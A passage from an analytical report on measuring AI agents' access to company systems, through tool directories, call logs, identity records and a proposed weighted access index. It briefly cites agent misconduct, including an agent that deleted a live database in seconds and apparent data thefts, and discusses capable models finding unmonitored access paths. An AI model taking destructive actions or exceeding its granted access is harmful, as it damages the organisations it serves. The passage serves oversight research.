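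Payment servers seem to have multiplied at about the same rate as everything else. Their number rose 34-fold in 13 months, while the total number of tools rose 36-fold. Both growth rates may be too high, because Stein first collected the older servers in October 2025 and would have missed any that their owners had deleted by then. Some of the 1,578 payment servers may also be unable to move money. The paper's text describes them as having "payment execution capabilities", but a caption describes them as servers with any tools for payments, and the scale that the model used to rate them starts with read-only access to things like invoices.

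More importantly, a published payment tool can't pay anyone until somebody connects it to money. One example in Stein's instructions to the model is a server that can send cryptocurrency and requires a wallet's private key. An agent gets access to a wallet when a user supplies the key, not when the developer publishes the server, and how much the agent can spend depends on what is in the wallet.

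Published tools may still be an early sign of what AI agents will be able to do. A developer put an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did the same in August. But published tools could become a weaker sign as AI writes more of them. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects tracking published tools to stop working if agents build their own as they need them, because nobody would publish those.

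### How many tools are there?

Larger collections have followed. Cohere, a developer of AI models, gathered 123,069 server listings from seven public directories in May 2026, and its *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools from those listings. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) report 1,328,233 tools from 124,267 servers.

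The two collections have almost the same number of servers, but one has nearly twice as many tools, most likely because Cohere recorded the tools that directories listed, while Tang and colleagues extracted them from the servers' source code. Duplicates affect the totals even more. Tang and colleagues began with 368,754 valid listings on 17 marketplaces, and the average server appeared about three times. Tool totals therefore depend on the counting method as much as machine-to-human ratios do.

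They also disagree about what the tools are for. Tang and colleagues put 85% of tools outside software development, while Stein's figure for software and IT is 67%. But Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, the web and AI, and much of what these contain would fit Stein's single category of designing and maintaining IT systems. Neither percentage alone is enough to tell whether agents are spreading beyond programming.

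Tang and colleagues also grouped tools that do the same job and found that 98.5% of the tools they could place have at least one alternative. For example, eighteen tools send an email through Gmail, and an agent that has one of them gains nothing from the other 17. The 953,172 tools they placed come down to 58,915 distinct capabilities, or about 16 tools for each. The grouping is approximate, since about 15% of the pairs they checked within a group weren't comparable. Growth in the number of tools can therefore greatly overstate growth in what agents can do.

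Cohere asked a stricter question, whether a tool can carry out an entire task from the US government's database of occupations. Only 2.6% of tools can. This test makes sense for a study of jobs but works poorly for a study of harm, because a tool that deletes a file can do plenty of damage without completing a recognised occupational task.

Cohere describes its collection as a measure of supply, not adoption. It also notes that companies build servers for their own systems and never publish them. Those private servers are probably the ones that connect agents to payroll, customer records and live databases, so all three collections have the poorest coverage of the access that matters most.

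### From supply to use

Somebody has to connect a published tool to an agent before the agent can use it. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of these connections in public code. Developers typically list an agent's servers in a configuration file, the kind of file in which GitGuardian found leaked keys. Tounoussi and colleagues collected 9,200 entries from these files and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. One entry connects RedisInsight, a program for browsing databases, to a server for GitHub whose tools include reading files and proposing code changes.

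That entry is closer to a grant of access than a download is, because it names a project and the tools its agents can be given. It doesn't show which code the agents can change, because that depends on the GitHub token each developer supplies. It also doesn't show that anyone has used the server, as Tounoussi and colleagues note.

Companies could search their own private code for the same entries. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found that 85% of 1,723 applications configured their servers in files, though the files had no common naming convention. Such a search can find access that an identity count misses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on employees' computers, cites documentation that a local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions". When an employee installs one, the configuration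 file changes but the directory of accounts doesn't, and the file can be found even when the agent isn't running.

Platform owners can measure use directly. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, runs an MCP server through which agents work in its products. Less than six months after the server's general release, Atlassian reported over a million monthly users and more than five million tool calls every working day, or about 100 calls per user in a month of 21 working days. Nearly a third of the calls write data, so agents make about 1.6 million changes each working day. Some 44% of the users aren't on software teams, which suggests that Stein's 90% reflects who downloads packages more than who uses agents.

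These figures cover what happens after an employee opens an AI product, which Okta's sign-on data leave out. Atlassian's server handles more calls in three working days than all the servers in Stein's download data had downloads in their busiest month. Yet it may barely appear in those data, because Atlassian hosts it and an agent can use it without installing anything. It would also add little to an identity count, since the agents connect through OAuth and work within existing permissions.

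Atlassian is promoting a product, and five million calls on one platform can't be extrapolated to the whole economy. The totals also don't show how calls are spread among customers. Even administrators seem to have wanted more detail about their own share, since a customer request, Atlassian's *MCP Server*, is for dashboards that break the calls down by user and by AI product.

A model developer can observe agents on many platforms instead of one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's programming interface. Claude rated each call for risk and for how independently the agent was working. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked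 irreversible.

Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. But Anthropic can't tell whether a trade its model ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. Its data cover only its own models, and it can see little of the systems its customers build.

Like any log, these data also show only the access that agents have used, not what else they had permission to do. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about agents' behaviour so far, but it doesn't show how much the same agents could do in future.

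### Tools and identities compared

An indicator of AI access should single out AI, distinguish reading from acting, and show whose systems are exposed, but none of these measures does all three.

| Measure | Singles out AI? | Separates reading from acting? | Shows whose systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools (Stein, Cohere, Tang and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes, once someone sorts them | No |
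| Downloads (Stein) | Mostly | Roughly, by assuming every tool is used | At most, the country of the download |
| Configuration entries (Tounoussi and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes, if the server's tools are known | The project, but not the account |
| Calls on one platform (Atlassian) | Mostly | Yes | Atlassian can tell, but it publishes totals |
| Calls to one developer's models (Anthropic) | Yes | Partly, from a model's ratings | Seldom |
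| Machine identity counts | Rarely | No | Yes, inside the organisation, but not in published ratios |
| Permission lists | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

Tool data best distinguish AI from other software. Developers write MCP servers for agents, so a rise in MCP tools can't come from shorter certificate lifetimes or a company splitting its software into smaller services. The entries are marked "mostly" because an ordinary script can also call an MCP server. The larger error is that tool data miss some of what agents can do, since an agent that types commands in a terminal may need no MCP server.

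The distinction between reading and acting is becoming less informative as agents move to general-purpose tools, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's study. The use of a tool that sends refunds is obvious, but one that clicks a mouse could be used to like a photograph or approve a bank transfer. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", the written instructions that agents follow when using such tools for particular jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) has since compared publicly shared skills with occupational tasks. This may show what a click is for, but not which account the agent is using.

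Identity records are the only source here that ties an agent's abilities to particular systems. Suppose two companies install the same payment server, and each company's agent makes ten small payments a week. One company connects the server to a test wallet that holds $50, and the other connects it to the main account it uses to pay suppliers. The published tool, the number of downloads and the call logs are the same for both. Only the account records, which include permissions and spending limits, show that one agent could lose $50 and the other could empty the company's main account.

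The same product can give users very different access. According to Microsoft, Atlassian's server has more than 46 tools, but the ones available depend on how a user logs in and what the user has approved. A published list of tools is the same for everyone. The OAuth grant shows which tools a particular agent can use, and the user's Jira permissions show which projects it can use them on.

Identity records also show access that an agent hasn't used yet, and when someone removes that access. If a company withdraws an agent's permission to issue refunds, the refund tool is still on GitHub and its download count doesn't fall. The log of calls will show no new refunds, but it would also show none in a week when no customer asked for one.

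## How could identity records be made into a usable indicator?

Identity records can link an AI agent to the systems it can change, but a simple count discards that information. An indicator could keep it by scoring each account and adding up the scores. The index below is only an illustration with arbitrary weights, and nobody publishes one like it.

### A worked example

The index covers every identity in a company, including employees' own accounts, because agents often act through those. Each identity *i* gets three numbers:

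- *a(i)* is the share of its use that is open to an AI agent, from 0 if no agent can use it to 1 if an agent can do everything the owner can.
- *w(i)* is a weight for its effective access, which includes what it can do through other systems.
- *t(i)* is the fraction of the time that the access is live.

Multiplying the three gives the identity's score, and the index is the sum of the scores:

*I* = Σ *a(i)* × *w(i)* × *t(i)*

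The share depends on what an agent could do with the account, not on what it has done. If a payroll clerk's assistant can use the clerk's mail but not the payment system, the account should go on two lines, with a share of 1 for mail and 0 for payments. A single share of 0.5 would wrongly credit the assistant with half the power to pay salaries. The time is how long the access lasts, so a 15-minute token that renews automatically counts as live all year.

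In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100,000 machine identities and a web hosting company has 2,000. The bank has 50 agents, each with its own read-only account. At the hosting company, 40 administrators each run an agent under their own account, which can change or delete anything on the servers. Read access has a weight of 1 and administrator access has a weight of 100.

| | Bank | Hosting company |
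|---|---|---|
| Machine identities | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Accounts open to agents | 50, read-only | 40, administrators' |
| Score of each (share × weight × time) | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Index | 50 | 4,000 |

The bank has 50 times as many machine identities as the hosting company, but the hosting company's index is 80 times higher. No agent can use 99,950 of the bank's identities, so they add nothing to its index. The hosting company's 40 accounts belong to people, so they are not counted among its 2,000 machine identities.

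The table assumes that all this access is live around the clock. If the administrators' accounts are live for only 40 of the week's 168 hours, the hosting company's index falls to 952. If the company switches on administrator rights for only two hours a week, the index falls to 48, just below the bank's. That would be misleading, because the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds to delete a live database. A publisher should therefore give the peak alongside the average. The peak here is still 4,000 if all the rights are live at once.

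### How much depends on the weights?

The ranking of these two firms is fairly reliable. The bank ranks higher only if administering has less than 1.25 times the weight of reading (50 ÷ 40), and hardly anyone would defend so low a weight. The 80-fold gap is much less reliable, because doubling the weight of administering doubles it.

Adding an insurer with 1,000 agents that can each edit claims makes the order itself uncertain:

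| Weights for reading, editing and administering | Bank | Hosting company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 1, 3, 100 | 50 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1, 5, 100 | 50 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 50 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

If an administrator's weight is 100, the insurer scores higher than the hosting company once the weight for editing exceeds 4. At a weight of 4, one agent that can administer servers counts as much as 25 that can edit claims. Reasonable people could put that ratio at 10 or 50, and no measurement will settle it. A company could base its weights on the cost of undoing the worst damage each account could do. That would give the weights a unit, but the costs would be estimates too.

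Publishing the number of agents at each level and letting readers choose the weights is safer. Some comparisons don't need weights. The insurer has more agents with at least read access than the bank does, and more with at least edit access, and neither has any with administrator access. The insurer therefore ranks above the bank under any weights that rise with the level of access.

### Overlapping access

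Adding agents' scores together counts shared access more than once. If all 40 administrator agents at the hosting company manage the same servers, each can reach everything the group can. Removing 39 of them would cut the index from 4,000 to 100, but the remaining agent could still reach every server. If each agent managed a different customer's servers, removing 39 would end access to 39 customers' servers, and the index would fall by the same amount.

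Alternatively, an analyst can start from the systems, find the highest level of access that any agent has to each one, give that level a weight, and add up the weights. Forty agents with access to the same servers then score 100 in total, while forty with access to separate servers score 4,000. This second total, the *reach*, is closer to a measure of how much all the agents can affect between them, which is what a reader worried about misaligned AI wants to know. The original sum is still useful for assessing the risk of accidents, because each agent adds another chance of a mistake.

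Reach can also be too low, since two permissions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, as in the customer-list leak described earlier. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined access as one of the two main gaps in existing methods for authorising agents. An analyst can add known dangerous combinations to the list of systems by hand, but nobody has a general method for finding them all.

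### Which records would supply the numbers?

The most direct way to find the share of identities open to AI is to label them in the company's directory. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own kind of directory entry, and other companies sell similar registries. A label works only if agents use the accounts that carry it. Microsoft already sees abuse of API keys and other shared secrets in connection with agents, and Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Agents on employees' own computers are even harder to label, and NIST notes that they make a central registry difficult to maintain.

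When an agent acts for an employee, a token can name both of them. The internet standard RFC 8693 provides a field for this, the "act" (actor) claim. Kumar and colleagues describe how their gateway uses it. Suppose an employee, Alice, asks an agent, invoice-helper, to check a payment. The agent obtains a token that represents Alice, then exchanges it at the company's login system for one that names Alice as the subject and invoice-helper as the actor. If invoice-helper passes the job to another agent, a further exchange adds that agent, so the final token lists everyone in the chain. The login system signs the token, so an agent can't edit the list without being detected.

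Such tokens let a company find out which employees' accounts agents use. Kumar and colleagues report that when security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, one search of the gateway's log gave the answer.

The act claim names a piece of software but doesn't record whether an AI model runs it, so an analyst must still look up invoice-helper in a registry. An agent that works through Alice's open browser never makes the exchange, so its actions carry no act claim. The gateway's log, like any other, also omits unused access, so analysts have to calculate the share from approvals and settings and use the logs to check them.

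It may also be unclear whether "invoice-helper" refers to a product or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers working on OAuth have often been imprecise about this distinction. If twenty copies had separate accounts, the sum would be twenty times as large, but the reach would be unchanged.

One agent can also appear under several names. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a design in which an agent makes one query with a token issued on the employee's behalf and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate program sends the agent's emails after someone approves them. An analyst has to find all three routes to know what the agent can do.

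Permission analysis tools can supply a first estimate of an agent's weight, but an analyst then has to add indirect routes, such as the deployment pipeline described earlier, and decide whether a human approval step justifies a lower weight. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. The analyst can use the log as a rough check for this. If a reviewer has approved all 4,000 requests, they may all have been sound, but a cautious analyst would still give the agent its full weight.

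**The time.** Approval records and account settings, unlike action logs, show when access starts and whether it has an end date.

### What is in use in late 2026?

Companies can already buy many of the parts. Kumar and colleagues' gateway, which is in everyday use, issues tokens that carry both names. Nvidia joined the suppliers in September 2026. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's platform as combining controls on running agents with optional monitoring by hardware. But Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March 2026 that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing"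 in use and deployment.

Standards for following an agent across several companies are further behind. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in May for a session on the problem. The task force declined the request in July, though Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that a session under that name took place at its later meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft also from May, describes audit records that would let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain from a user's request to the final action, even if the delegation changes along the way. Other proposals are at varying stages, and Flanagan cautions that discussion by the OAuth group doesn't make a proposal a standard.

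NIST's work on agent identity is still mostly preparation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk in November, reports that the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses. It also describes a planned project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents. In November, the project's page on the website of the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, gave its status as "Soliciting Comments" and left open whether a demonstration was the right approach. The page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The centre had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but not yet a draft project description.

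In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on agents. This work aims to help organisations secure their agents. It could make the records behind an index more consistent, but it includes no plan to collect or publish figures.

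### How the number would go wrong

Better records can look like more access. Suppose a company has 400 read-only agents, of which 100 are in its registry, so its index is 100. If the platform starts registering every agent automatically, the index rises to 400, although no agent can do anything new.

Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they change a definition, and their usual remedy would work here. For one period, the publisher calculates the index with and without the newly registered agents, then uses the difference to join the two series. It can also look up when each new entry's access began. If 250 of the 300 newly registered agents already had access a year earlier, the publisher should add 250 to last year's figure.

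Firms would also respond to being judged by the index. The hosting company could move its 40 agents from the administrators' accounts to one shared administrator account. If all 40 manage the same servers, the sum drops from 4,000 to 100, but the agents keep their access and no one can tell from the logs which agent did what. Rewarding this would make companies less safe. Reach is also preferable because it doesn't change when accounts merge, although a firm could still lower it by listing ten databases as one system.

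The easiest way to game the indicator is to leave an agent unregistered or call it ordinary automation. A publisher can discourage this by giving a range. The low end includes only accounts confirmed to be open to agents, and the high end adds every unchecked account. If the hosting company hasn't checked 300 of its machine identities, and 20 of those have administrator rights, its range is 4,000 to 6,280 (4,000 + 20 × 100 + 280 × 1). A company with poor records then gets a wide range instead of a single low number. The range still misses agents on accounts wrongly marked as free of AI.

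A company can roughly estimate how many AI agents it has missed by comparing two separately compiled lists, such as its registry and the results of a search of employees' laptops. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the registry has 60 agents, the laptop search finds 50, and 20 are in both, the estimated total is 150 (60 × 50 ÷ 20). The two lists together contain 90 different agents, so about 60 are missing from both.

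This method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. If the registry mostly covers cloud agents and the search mostly finds local ones, few agents will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. If an employee hides an agent from both, the estimate will be too low. The estimate is reasonable evidence that a registry is incomplete, but it is a poor substitute for finding the missing agents.

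### Tests before anyone relies on it

A publisher can test an index on a copy of a company's records by making one change at a time and checking whether the index moves as it should.

| Change | A valid index | A count of machine identities |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that reads orders gains the right to issue refunds | Rises | Stays the same |
| The company withdraws that right | Falls | Stays the same |
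| An AI agent takes over a script's account | Rises | Stays the same |
| 1,000 certificates renew with the same permissions | Stays the same | Rises if it includes every certificate issued that year |
| 50 agents move from one shared account to 50 labelled accounts with the same permissions | Stays the same | Rises |
| An automatic rule replaces the engineer who reviewed an agent's code | Rises | Stays the same |

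Reach passes the test with 50 labelled accounts, but the simple sum fails because it would rise fifty-fold. Both measures fail the test with the automatic rule if the weights come only from permission lists.

Broad levels such as "read" and "edit" will also hide some changes. An agent moves up a level when it is first allowed to issue refunds, but not when its refund limit rises from $50 to $50,000. A company whose agents handle money would need a finer scale for payments.

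These tests check the index's arithmetic, but not whether the records are accurate. To check the records, the company could give a security tester the same access as one agent, in a copy of its systems, and ask the tester to reach as much as possible. If the tester gets into a database that the index lists as out of reach, the index has missed a path. Repeating this for twenty agents chosen at random would give some idea of how often that happens. A failure to get in would be weaker evidence that the index is right, because a capable model might find a path that the tester didn't.

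The hardest test of an index is whether companies that score high on it later have more incidents in which agents misuse their access. No one can start collecting the data for this test until someone publishes an index.

### Who could publish it?

Suppliers of directories and security software are best placed to do this because they already hold the records. Microsoft tells investors how many agents its registry contains. It could also report how many of them can change data and how many have administrator rights, at least for agents whose permissions are in its own directory. These figures would cover only one supplier's customers and miss access through other systems, but they would be more informative than the total alone. Suppliers may be reluctant to publish them, however, because a rise in agents with administrator rights would look worse than a rise in agents overall.

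Regulators could require the figures from all the companies they supervise. In Europe, some of the information they need may come from work on legal compliance. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that a company that supplies an AI agent must first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. They also sort agents into nine common types, with the usual actions of each. A finance agent, for example, may trigger payments, and a coding agent may install code on test servers. This classification could help regulators agree on levels of access. But the inventory requirement is their interpretation of the law, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. A supplier also doesn't necessarily know which accounts a customer will connect to its product, so regulators would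 need figures from customers too.

Governments could publish figures about their own AI agents, but they may not have the data. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

The need for secrecy is an obstacle, because attackers could use a detailed index for one company to identify which agents are worth hijacking. Sector totals would reveal less, as long as no single firm dominates. If one bank accounts for 90% of a sector's total, publishing the total comes close to publishing that bank's figure, so the regulator would have to withhold the total or combine it with another sector's.

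Identity records can expose employees and customers. Flanagan's main concern is that identifiers for agents could let outsiders connect one person's activities across many services and learn what the person was trying to achieve. An index needs only totals, which a company can calculate internally and report without releasing the records, although an auditor would sometimes need to inspect them.

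Checking all 100,000 of the bank's machine identities at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than nine years of one person's work. The bank could instead check all of its most powerful accounts, of which there may be only a few hundred, and a random sample of 400 from the rest. The random sample would take about 67 hours. If 2% of it turned out to be open to agents, the true share among the accounts it was drawn from would probably be between 1% and 4%. That estimate is too imprecise to detect small changes from one quarter to the next, but it would show a tenfold rise.

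Keeping the records accurate may take more work than counting them. Kumar and colleagues found that the standards behind their gateway were mature and the hard part was organisational. They had to persuade every team to send its agents' requests through the gateway, and get the company's login system to support a token exchange the identity team had never needed before. A company that hasn't done this could still produce an index, but with a wide range of uncertainty.
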